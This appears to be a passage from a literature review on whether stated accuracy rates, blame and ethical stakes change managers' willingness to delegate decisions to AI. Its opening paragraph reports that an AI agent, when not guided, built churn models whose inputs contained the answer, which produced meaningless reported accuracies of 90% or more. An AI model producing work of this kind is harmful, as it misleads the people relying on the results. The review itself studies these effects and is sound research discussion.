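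Without guidance, the agent tended to use some of the data to invent a measure of who was likely to leave, and then "predict" that measure from the same data. The resulting model had a reported accuracy of 90% or more, but the figure was meaningless because the model's inputs already contained the answer. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted one with this kind of flaw. An executive who received such a model would see a high stated accuracy and have no reason to doubt it.

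Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data work and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher ratings were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI, but their work was not significantly more complete or more valid. Only 17 pieces of work were graded for validity, so a correlation would have had to reach almost 0.5 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

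Expertise helped people understand their results, but not always. On questions about how the models worked, experts in data science averaged 51% and novices 22%. Two experts, but no novices, noticed the circular reasoning in their own model. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the whole task to the agent and run out of time before reviewing the result.

Ma and colleagues also found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they actually delegated to the agent. This is another reason for caution about Samland's results, which consist entirely of such statements. But Ma and colleagues studied a small sample in a single company, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test.

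### Whether a percentage is too weak

Samland's preferred explanation for the null result is that a lower stated accuracy rate is too weak to trigger algorithm aversion, which usually follows errors that people see. The experiments above support part of this. Observed accuracy affected behaviour much more than stated accuracy did, and Dietvorst and colleagues found strong aversion after people watched an algorithm fail.

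However, a lower accuracy rate should make people less willing to delegate even if it triggers no aversion, because a less accurate system is a worse choice. The absence of aversion could explain why people didn't overreact to the 80% figure, but not why they would ignore the difference in accuracy altogether.

Stated accuracy also affected behaviour in the larger experiments, particularly before people had any feedback. In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, reading 90% instead of 60% had effects of 0.17 to 0.37 standard deviations before feedback among people working with the weaker model. The difference in Samland's data, about 0.25 standard deviations, is within that range. The simplest explanation is that stated accuracy had a modest effect in Samland's study and the sample was too small to detect it. The comparison is imperfect because Samland asked about a single hypothetical decision and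 his two accuracy figures were only 19 points apart.

No experiment described here compares a low stated accuracy with the same number of visible mistakes. Researchers could tell one group that a system is right in 16 cases out of 20, show a second group the same total for cases they had worked on, and let a third group watch all 20 cases, including the four mistakes. If only the third group became reluctant to delegate, Samland's explanation would look much stronger. If the second group also became reluctant, the deciding factor would be whether the record comes from people's own cases.

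### Decisions without a track record

Like participants in the first half of these experiments, before the feedback, executives facing a strategic decision usually have a stated accuracy rate but few or no results of their own. Stated accuracy had its largest effects at this stage, so it could matter more for strategic decisions than for routine ones, where people soon rely on their own experience instead.

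But executives may judge the AI by their experience with it on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. People whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for what people believed.

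Suppose two executives use the same AI assistant, and neither has seen it recommend a new market. One thinks it is right 90% of the time when it summarises reports, and the other thinks 60%. If beliefs carry over in the same way, the first will expect its market recommendations to be about 9 percentage points more accurate than the second will.

A company can give its managers more relevant experience by having them practise on smaller decisions. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so they learn how good they are at the task. A retailer that opens twenty shops a year could have its managers and an AI system separately predict each shop's first-year sales, then compare both predictions with the actual sales. After two years it would have forty cases from its own business, though forecasting a shop's sales in a familiar country is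 easier than deciding whether to enter a new one.

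## Evidence from managers, founders and other business users

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers or crowd workers, and few of the tasks related to running a company. Managers may respond differently, because they know their own business, answer for the results and often use AI already. Experiments with managers or business tasks have seldom varied a stated accuracy rate by itself. Several have varied something similar, such as the quality of an AI's advice or what participants read about AI's performance.

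### Delegating strategic and hiring decisions

Leyer and Schneider (2019), in *ME, YOU OR AI?*, found that people were less likely to delegate a strategic decision to AI than to another person. In their policy-capturing design, participants judged a series of cases, and the researchers inferred from the answers which details mattered. People also reacted more strongly to the outcome of a decision when they had delegated it to a person than when they had delegated it to AI. Fear of regret is therefore an unlikely reason for their reluctance to use AI, at least if people can predict how they will feel. Because the study compared an AI system with a person, it doesn't show whether people would have delegated as readily to a more accurate AI system.

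Senior executives seem to welcome AI when it only advises. *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) reports a vignette experiment in which 150 senior executives considered an investment in research and development. They trusted AI-based advice more than human advice. They also thought it led to better decisions, partly because the process seemed more structured. Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, though trusting AI advice more is a mistake only if the advice isn't good enough to justify it. Taking advice leaves the decision with the executive, so the result doesn't show that executives would delegate the decision to AI.

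Schneider and Leyer (2019), in *Me or information technology?*, studied delegation of a personal strategic decision, the choice of a new job. According to the publisher's summary, *Study examines individuals' willingness to use artificial intelligence in career choices* (2019), each of the 310 participants imagined holding several job offers, read the advantages and disadvantages of each, and could either choose one or let an algorithm choose. The algorithm could supposedly pick the objectively best offer, which is close to a stated accuracy of 100%.

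The complexity of the choice had no effect on delegation, although a harder choice should make people more willing to delegate to an algorithm that good, because they are more likely to choose badly themselves. People with low situational awareness, meaning a weak grasp of their situation, were more likely to delegate. Perhaps people respond more to how well they feel they understand a decision than to how hard it is. They may also have doubted that any job could be objectively best, since someone who wants to live near her parents, for example, has little use for an algorithm that ranks offers by salary and prospects.

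In two hiring studies reported in *Hybrid Business Decisions* (Omura and Francisco, 2025), a total of 320 US decision-makers reported a stronger intention to delegate to AI when the hiring task was more complex. In their comments, participants attributed this to AI's technical capabilities, but they generally preferred a human to make the final decision. The result may not apply to decisions such as market entry. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may see complexity as a volume of information that a machine can sort, but a market entry is complex mainly because nobody knows how customers and rivals will react.

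People may keep control even when they would gain more by delegating. In a negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants had access to an AI system that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. On every turn they could use it or act alone. They preferred the adviser but gained most, on average, with the AI that negotiated for them. That system proposed trades that made some people better off and nobody worse off, so even players who never used it received better offers. But in a real negotiation, a company might refuse to delegate for reasons that a game leaves out, such as its relationship with a supplier.

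### Productivity, jobs and intended adoption

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested whether information about AI's effects changes managers' plans. They recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom who supervised at least one employee, and showed each a two-minute video. One group saw evidence that AI raises productivity, another saw evidence that it displaces workers, and a control group saw neutral facts about AI companies. The study then measured intended adoption by asking managers how likely they were to introduce or expand AI in their teams and whether they would argue for it at work.

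The productivity video had no significant average effect. This null result is much more informative than Samland's because it rules out average effects above 0.2 standard deviations, while Samland's data are compatible with an effect of nearly 0.6.

But showing people evidence about productivity is a different treatment from stating an accuracy rate. An AI tool that halves the time it takes to draft a report can raise productivity even if every third draft contains a mistake, provided the mistakes are easy to find. A system that is right about 99% of market entries may save no time if the board insists on repeating the analysis. The productivity video also described AI tools in general, while an accuracy rate describes one system at one task. Studies of productivity usually measure people working with AI, who can catch its errors, but a manager who delegates a decision needs to know how often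 the system is right without anyone correcting it.

The managers may also have known most of what was in the productivity video. Before watching, more than 70% felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. Among managers whose teams used AI less, the video raised willingness to argue for it by around 0.2 standard deviations. If people respond mainly to performance information that is new to them, a stated accuracy rate could matter more for strategic decisions than for everyday tasks, because few executives have seen an AI system choose a market.

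The video about job displacement lowered managers' intended adoption of AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so that about two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. It also lowered their hiring plans by about 0.2 standard deviations. If they had simply concluded that AI could replace their staff, they would have planned to hire less but adopt more AI.

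Merritt and colleagues calculate that lower ratings of AI's benefits and higher ratings of its risks account about equally for the fall in managers' intention to adopt AI. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers did not vary those beliefs separately. But the video made managers much less willing to use AI even though it did not claim that AI makes more mistakes than they think.

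### What founders believe and what they would delegate

In a June 2026 working paper, researchers surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups and measured their beliefs about AI's capability separately from their willingness to delegate to it. Their companies had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold something that used generative AI. The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human. They then gave the probability that they would assign this work to a human alone, a human working with AI, or AI alone.

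Even these founders preferred to keep a person involved. The average probability was 74% for a human with AI, 42% for a human alone and 39% for AI alone. Samland's participants rated only how likely they were to leave the decision to the AI system. Given the option of a human working with AI, many might have preferred it at either accuracy rate.

The researchers then showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. This information was closer to a stated accuracy rate than the productivity video was, because it concerned the task founders might delegate. Founders who saw the optimistic version rated AI's capability about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic one, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone.

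If the information affected delegation only by changing beliefs, each extra point of perceived capability made founders about 0.8 points more willing to delegate. At that rate, a manager whose perceived accuracy rose by 19 points, the gap between Samland's two figures, would become about 15 points more willing. But the 0.8 estimate is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and the founders' beliefs moved only 5 points. Performance information may have a small effect on delegation mainly because people who already have views about AI don't revise them much.

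Beliefs about AI's ability also left most of the differences between founders unexplained. Founders who thought AI could match a skilled human on about half of inquiries still varied widely in their willingness to let it work alone. One might worry about losing customers after a bad answer, while another might be eager to avoid hiring a support team. Under the earlier rule for delegating, they could agree on *p*, the system's chance of being right, but differ on how bad a mistake would be or how much they value control.

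An AEA RCT Registry entry (2025) that appears to describe this experiment lists three outcomes: beliefs, delegation preferences, and delegation preferences after controlling for changes in beliefs. The third should be read with the same caution as Samland's models with rationality ratings, because the information can change the beliefs. Comparing the two groups of founders without this control avoids the problem.

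Customer service is also much easier to delegate than a strategic decision. A startup can let AI answer a hundred inquiries, read the answers and stop using it the next day. Founders who are reluctant to delegate customer service would probably be more reluctant to delegate a decision about entering a market.

### Recruiters with an accuracy rate

The business experiment closest to Samland's gave professional recruiters an accuracy rate for the AI system that advised them. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose which candidates to interview based only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken a standard test of mathematical skill, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong.

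Some recruiters worked without AI. Each of the others read that their AI's recommendations had been correct in more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases. These rates were true or nearly true. The best system simply reported whether the candidate's test score was high enough. Recruiters could overrule the AI each time, so the study measured how much they relied on it, not whether they delegated the decision to it.

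The table shows their last 32 decisions, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The "Expected if ignored" column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often recruiters would agree with the AI if they ignored it, judged as well as recruiters without it, and made mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| Stated accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Expected if ignored | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
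|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 99% | 85% | 72% | 85% | 19 |
| About 85% | 74% | 66% | 74% | 19 |
| About 75% | 53% | 61% | 75% | 30 |
| No AI | – | – | 72% | 20 |

Recruiters followed the more accurate systems much more often. Some of this difference would have arisen anyway, because a competent recruiter agrees more often with a system that is usually right. Agreement was 11 points higher with the 99% system than with the 85% system, and about 7 of those points could have arisen even if everyone had ignored the AI. The contrast with the 75% system is harder to explain this way, because three-quarters of its recommendations were correct and recruiters who followed only 53% of them must have rejected many correct ones.

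The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the stated accuracy rate. Recruiters with a better system also read a more favourable description of it ("extremely well" instead of "well"), and the descriptions of the two weaker systems mentioned mistakes on close decisions. All the recruiters then practised on eight applications with the AI and learned after each whether their own decision was right, so they had also observed the AI's accuracy before Dell'Acqua measured their reliance on it.

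Dell'Acqua's theory is that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI or pay a cost *C* to check the candidate properly, which guarantees a correct decision. A correct decision is worth 1, and *P* is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal. She checks only if:

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

A better AI can lead to worse decisions. If *C* is 0.1, she checks when the AI leaves her 85% sure, and she is always right. When it leaves her 92% sure, she follows it without checking and is right 92% of the time.

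The recruiters' behaviour only partly fits this theory. Those with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than anyone else. They also made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% system, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, the difference was larger and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The experiment is some evidence that people check a more accurate system less, and weaker evidence that companies should buy a less accurate one.

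Executives have much more reason to check. In the earlier market-entry example, the difference between a right and a wrong decision was €50 million, and deciding cost €0.5 million. That makes *C* 0.01, so an executive who could find the right answer by checking would check a system that was 80% accurate and be indifferent about checking one that was 99% accurate. In practice, analysis can't guarantee the right answer about a market, which makes checking less valuable. But a manager who plans to investigate thoroughly anyway has less use for the vendor's accuracy figure.

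Experience may also reduce the benefit of a very accurate system. With the 99% system, recruiters who reported considerable experience in hiring were correct 11 percentage points more often than similar recruiters without AI, compared with 17 points for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua attributes the smaller gain to experienced recruiters being more likely to trust their own judgement. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be due to chance, but if it is real, senior executives may respond less to a high accuracy rate than Samland's participants did.

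### Good advice and good returns

Two laboratory experiments varied performance in business tasks, but their participants were not managers. In *Better Decisions with Good Advice from Humans or Algorithms?*, Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues gave people superior or inferior business advice from either a human or an algorithm. People gave better advice more weight, but they discounted the algorithm's advice more than the human's. As a result, superior advice improved their decisions less when it came from an algorithm, although they still did better with it than with no advice. They did worse with inferior advice than with none.

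A company should therefore want its managers to tell good advice from bad, not just use more of it. Daschner and Obermaier point out in *The Effects of Performance Feedback and Advice Representation on Advice Usage* that research on how to increase the use of algorithms in business forecasting has largely ignored the risk that the algorithm's advice is relatively poor. A stated accuracy rate is useful if it makes people rely less on a weak system as well as more on a strong one.

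The other laboratory experiment, published in 2023, measured full delegation. Researchers in Mannheim put 114 people, mostly students, into small groups. In each group, the person who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose whether this person or an algorithm would invest for them, and could not invest for themselves. They knew the algorithm was designed to maximise the expected return, but received no accuracy rate for it.

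There were ten rounds, each with six choices between a bond that always paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock had a 70% chance of paying €5 in a good round and a 30% chance in a bad one. Nobody knew which kind of round it was, so the manager and the algorithm had to infer it from the payments. After each round, the investors saw how much the manager and the algorithm had earned and could switch between them. One round determined each investor's pay.

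When fees were equal, 56% of investors initially chose the algorithm, which is not significantly different from half. The share fell to 44% by the fourth round, then rose to 63% in the last two rounds as evidence accumulated that the algorithm earned more. Each extra euro the algorithm had earned made investors about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it, and they responded about as strongly to the human manager's earnings. They did not punish the algorithm more than the human manager for mistakes. When fees differed, more than 80% chose the cheaper option.

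These results differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandoned a better algorithm after watching it make mistakes. The difference may be because the investors saw ten rounds of results with running totals. It may also be because they could not rely on their own judgement instead, although Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion to the algorithm when the alternative was another person. The investors were choosing between two outside options on the basis of money, which may be closer to a board comparing two outside advisers than to an executive deciding whether to delegate her own decision.

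The investment task also shows how much an accuracy rate depends on what counts as right. By the last decision of a round, the algorithm had identified the better investment 87% of the time. But the better investment paid more only 70% of the time, so the algorithm's final choice paid more in about 65% of cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 87% or 65% accuracy. Investors judged by results without separating skill from luck, which probably explains why they moved to the better performer so slowly. Market entries have the same problem because their results also depend partly on luck.

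Better performance increased use in all three of these experiments, which involved recruiters, people taking business advice and investors. Participants in each could observe the quality of the advice or the results, or had practised with the system. In a 2024 economics experiment, telling people how well an algorithm performed also made them more willing to rely on it, although they still used it less than would have benefited them.

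### When only the label changes

Managers also respond to cues unrelated to accuracy. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers in finance and human resources five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review them. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, and others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were identical, and nobody received an accuracy rate. The main outcome was how well managers checked the work, a form of reliance.

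Labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no significant effect on any main outcome across all 813 managers in the analysis. Effects did appear among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, which 23% of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey reported. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 7 points (about 16%) lower on a 100-point measure of review accuracy than those who thought they had used an AI tool. The measure combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct.

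With the AI employee, the same managers checked the work less carefully than with the AI tool but were more likely to ask for somebody else to review it, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. The share who asked was 50% with the AI tool and about 22 points higher with the AI employee. With the AI employee, managers also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

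The descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use, as well as in the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had worked on their team for six months, which might suggest a track record. But Alex, the human employee, had been there just as long, and managers did not check his work less carefully. A more serious limit is that the effects come from a minority of the sample. Companies that put AI on their organisational charts also differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when dividing managers by AI use, industry or company size.

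The label did not change how much decision authority managers recommended giving to AI systems, but it affected how carefully some of them supervised the work. A company that measured only willingness to delegate, as Samland did, would have missed this change. Managers can formally keep the final decision but let the system make it in practice by approving its output without much checking.

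## Responsibility, justification and ethical stakes

An executive who enters the wrong market may lose her job, even if the decision looked sensible at the time. She therefore has reason to ask who will get the blame for a failure, as well as how likely a failure is. Depending on who would be blamed, a system's accuracy rate could matter a great deal to her or hardly at all.

### How blame changes the value of accuracy

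Suppose a manager receives blame *B* for a bad outcome if she made the decision herself and *D* if she delegated it. As before, *p* is the probability that the system's decision is correct and *q* the probability that hers is. Her expected blame is (1 − *q*)*B* if she decides and (1 − *p*)*D* if she delegates.

Raising the system's accuracy from 80% to 99% reduces her expected blame from delegating by 0.19 × *D*. This matters little to a manager who can pass most of the blame on, and a lot to one whose board would be furious that she trusted a machine. In the table, the manager is right 65% of the time and *B* is 10, so her expected blame from deciding herself is 3.5. The last column assumes she cares only about blame.

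| Blame if a delegated decision fails (*D*) | Expected blame, 80% system | Expected blame, 99% system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | Delegate to either |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | Delegate to either |
| 30 | 6 | 0.3 | Delegate only to the 99% system |

The stated accuracy might also change *D*. After a failure, a board could ask why the manager handed the decision to a system she knew would fail one time in five. She would have a better defence if the vendor had promised 99%. The figure could therefore affect her choice even if she didn't believe it.

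### Managers who could pass on the blame

In *Managerial advice-taking* (2024), Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether managers use advice to make better decisions or to share responsibility for bad ones. A market research agency recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. The researchers kept the 143 who answered every comprehension question correctly. Of these, 87 had worked for at least 20 years.

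Each manager ran a fictional business unit that made walking frames, and had to forecast the next year's sales. Their adviser was either a human marketing expert or an AI system. Managers saw five years of sales alongside the adviser's past forecasts, then the adviser's recommendation for the coming year, which they could adjust. They earned €1.25 plus a tiny share of the unit's profit, up to a total of €1.92. If their forecast missed actual sales by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and they would have to write a justification of at least 200 characters.

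Some managers had a way out. If they left the recommendation unchanged, they would not have to justify it, however wrong it turned out to be. Aschauer and colleagues call an adviser with this rule "blamable". The recommendation was deliberately poor, because it came from a formula that lags behind when sales are growing:

next forecast = 0.7 × last year's sales + 0.3 × last year's forecast

Managers with a blamable adviser could therefore improve the forecast or protect themselves, but not both.

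| Adviser | Blamable | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers adjusted the forecast by 2.3 percentage points less (about 0.44 standard deviations) when they could blame the human expert. They adjusted it slightly more when they could blame the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

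Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers focus on sharing responsibility when they can, and otherwise on accuracy. Their data support this only for human advisers. In their regression, having a blamable adviser reduced adjustments by 2.9 points (p = 0.008), but because the model includes an interaction, that estimate applies only to managers advised by a human. Across all 143 managers, the correlation between having a blamable adviser and the size of the adjustment was −0.09, which is not significant. The difference between the human and AI results just missed significance (p = 0.059).

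The exclusions add some doubt. Of the remaining managers, 56 had a blamable adviser and 87 did not. If the researchers assigned managers evenly, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The comprehension questions probably removed more people from the blamable groups, which creates the same problem as Samland's attention checks.

Managers may avoid writing a justification simply because it is tedious. Aschauer and colleagues reply that it would have been just as tedious for managers with an AI adviser, who did not avoid it. This is a fair argument, but it depends on the difference that just missed statistical significance.

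The researchers also report that managers were more willing to use the AI as a scapegoat if they saw it as socially competent. Among managers with a blamable AI, those who rated it low on social competence adjusted its forecast by 6.85% on average, and those who rated it high by 4.48%. This evidence is thin, because the averages imply that only about 12 managers gave the high ratings, and the interaction was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071). The ratings also came from a questionnaire about attitudes to robots, with items such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot", so they may measure managers' comfort with machines in general rather than how socially skilled this AI seemed.

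### Blame and track records

The effects of blame and accuracy could easily have been hard to separate in this study. In their theory, Aschauer and colleagues describe blamable advisers as those a manager's superiors respect, such as a sophisticated AI with a good track record. If they had described the advisers this way in the experiment, managers might have followed the blamable ones only because they seemed more likely to be right.

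In the experiment, every manager saw the same sales history, past forecasts and recommendation, and only the rule about justification differed. Managers also rated the human and the AI as about equally competent. But in a real company, a system with a good record is usually both more likely to be right and easier to blame.

### Why blame is a poor explanation of Samland's result

Samland cites this study as evidence that managers sometimes use algorithms to avoid blame rather than to decide more accurately. Managers who do this might pay little attention to the difference between 80% and 99%. Samland's participants, however, were accountable whether or not they delegated, so *D* was as large as *B* in the terms used above. Aschauer and colleagues report that managers focused on accuracy when they could not blame the adviser. The accuracy rate should therefore have mattered more to Samland's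 participants than it would in a company where managers can blame the AI.

The study also did not vary accuracy, so it cannot show that managers who want to avoid blame ignore accuracy. On average, managers who could have used an AI to avoid blame did not do so.

If participants did not feel accountable in such a short survey, they had no blame to avoid, and the explanation fails for a different reason.

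Accountability could still have affected how willing people were to delegate at either stated accuracy rate. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Stout, Dennis and Wells in which people who expected to justify their decisions preferred to let a software agent make travel arrangements. Perhaps the same motive helps explain why Samland's participants leaned towards delegating. Researchers would have to vary both accountability and stated accuracy in the same study to find out.

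### Whether an AI can take the blame

It may be harder to shift blame for a decision onto an AI system than onto a person. In an experiment reported in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 people chose an adviser for a medical or financial decision and rated how responsible each adviser would be. They saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and this perception affected their preference for a human beyond any effect of the adviser's competence. A more accurate algorithm would not necessarily persuade someone who wants to share the responsibility.

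People may hold themselves more responsible for a team's mistake when their teammate is an AI rather than a human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to consider a bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member had caused it. In the first study, 302 people imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The average was 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one.

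In three further studies, the gap was between 9 and 14 points. It appeared whether people judged themselves or someone else, and for both a minor filing error and serious harm. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human teammate, which seems to explain why they held the person working with it more responsible. If boards reason the same way, an executive who works with an AI will get more of the blame for a failure than one who works with a colleague.

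But these were hypothetical cases about teams. An executive who delegates a decision entirely gives the AI more autonomy, so others might hold her less responsible. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task that ended badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine rather than to a human. It is therefore unclear how much blame an executive can avoid by delegating a market entry decision to AI.

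### Accuracy rates when someone will check the answer

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, an accounting working paper from November 2023, tested more directly whether the need to justify a judgement changes the effect of an accuracy rate. The researchers asked 410 online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, which the paper calls an operating decision. Others had to report its value on a small-business loan application, a reporting decision that a lender would review.

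After making a first estimate, each participant received one that was 6% lower from either an estate agent named Val Jones or an online valuation algorithm. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate, meaning within $5,000 of the sale price, while the others received no accuracy rate. The table shows the average weight of advice (how far people moved towards the adviser's estimate).

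| Adviser | Decision | No accuracy rate | 90% accuracy rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Whether to sell | 0.58 | 0.67 | +0.09 |
| Human | Value for a loan | 0.58 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Algorithm | Whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 | +0.12 |
| Algorithm | Value for a loan | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

Across all groups, stating the accuracy rate raised the weight of advice from 0.60 to 0.70, or about 0.3 standard deviations. It increased reliance on both advisers when people were deciding whether to sell, but only on the human adviser when they were reporting to a lender.

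The researchers had predicted this pattern. They argue that people who expect to justify a judgement examine the evidence more critically, so they notice that a 90% accurate adviser makes mistakes, and that they are less forgiving when the mistakes are an algorithm's. In support, they found that the accuracy rate made the human adviser, but not the algorithm, seem more credible to people filling in the loan application.

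However, people filling in the application already gave the algorithm a weight of 0.72 without an accuracy rate, so the weight had less room to rise. They may have thought a lender would see an algorithm as objective. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% chose the algorithm when their goal was an objective estimate, and 37% chose it when their goal was an accurate one. That difference could be due to chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.09). If it is real, some people choose an algorithm because it looks impartial rather than because they expect it to be right.

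The main result is also fragile, because the interaction between adviser, decision and accuracy rate has a two-sided p-value of about 0.047. People felt only slightly more pressure to justify their use of the advice for the loan application (3.82 on a seven-point scale) than for the other decision (3.44), so the two decisions may have differed in other ways that mattered more.

It is hard to say whether a market entry is more like an operating decision or a loan application. The paper counts strategic choices, such as buying or selling an asset, as operating decisions, where the accuracy rate increased reliance on the algorithm. But an executive must also defend her choice to a board, much as an applicant must satisfy a lender. If a market entry is more like a loan application, a high accuracy rate may add little.

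Both comparisons are between giving a rate and giving none. A footnote describes a pilot study that compared 90% with 99%, which is closer to Samland's comparison than the main experiment is. The pilot also produced a null result, with no significant difference in the weight of advice (p = 0.85). The footnote gives neither the averages nor the number of participants, so the pilot may have been just as likely to miss a modest effect. If there really is no difference, people may treat all rates above some level as equally high, although 80% could still fall below that level.

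### Delegating moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people generally object to machines making moral decisions in hypothetical dilemmas. Hüholt and Szech gave participants a real decision of their own. They could give $5 to a charity that would provide a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to one that would provide vitamin A for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn the result. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

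In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI, compared with 7% when they could hand it to another participant. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the shares were 28% for AI and 18% for another participant. Nobody received an accuracy rate or any other information about how good the AI was. AI was more attractive than another participant, but most people in every group still kept the decision.

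The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech suggest that real consequences make people want to escape responsibility, and that an AI gives them a better excuse than another person would. Among people in the first experiment who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision. Only 4% of those who delegated to a human gave that reason, while 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

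People also seem to change their opinion of the AI to suit the situation. Everyone, including those who could delegate only to a human, rated its ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Possible delegate | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Human | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so earlier attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the pattern. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves the AI is capable so that they can delegate to it without guilt. Real stakes may instead have made people think harder about what an AI could do. The shift between hypothetical and real donations is small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale.

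If the interpretation is right, perceived ability is both a cause and a result of wanting to delegate. This adds to the doubts about the association Samland found between willingness to delegate and trust in AI's fairness, because people who wanted to hand over the decision may have rated AI as fairer to justify delegating it.

Hüholt and Szech argue that this self-persuasion is possible because an AI's moral ability is so hard to judge. A stated accuracy rate might make self-persuasion harder, since "80% accurate" is difficult to reinterpret, or it might equally give people a ready-made excuse. Nobody seems to have tested this. Even a system that is right 99% of the time about whether closing a plant will save money could still give the workers' jobs less weight than the executive would.

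A sense of responsibility can lead people to involve an AI even when its accuracy is irrelevant. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which then gave the recipient the code needed to collect the payment. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. They gave significantly less than those who did not, and participants who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. People who already planned to give less may have been more likely to involve the AI, so its involvement did not necessarily make anyone less generous.

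These results seem to conflict with those of Aschauer and colleagues, whose managers did not use an AI to avoid responsibility. This may be because the participants who gave to charity or divided $10 had mainly their own consciences to satisfy, while the managers had to imagine answering to a board. Using an AI may be enough to ease a person's conscience but not to satisfy a board. An executive who closes a plant has to do both, and no experiment described here separates the two.

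Hüholt and Szech describe a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a fictional layoff decision. People acting on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate the decision to AI than people acting for others. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was to relieve the burden of responsibility. People who would be affected by the decision generally preferred a human to make it when the decision-maker was acting on their own behalf.

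### Ethics and losses in Samland's experiment

Samland's participants may have been less willing to delegate the plant closure because it was a loss rather than because it raised an ethical problem. In their first experiment, Hüholt and Szech tested the effect of a loss while keeping the moral trade-off the same. Half the participants chose which charity would receive a donation, and the other half chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy.

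Among people who could delegate to the AI, 17.7% did so in the gain version and 16.2% in the loss version (p = 0.69), which suggests that a loss alone does not deter people from delegating to AI. Steffel and colleagues had earlier found that people are more likely to delegate a choice made on someone else's behalf when all the options are bad. If that applied to Samland's scenario, the loss would have made people more willing to delegate the closure, and the deterrent effect of ethics would be larger than it appears.

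But with about 200 people in each version, the donation result is too imprecise to settle the matter. It is compatible with a loss lowering delegation to the AI by 9 percentage points or raising it by 6. Destroying a voucher is also much less serious than closing a factory, and the participant loses nothing by it.

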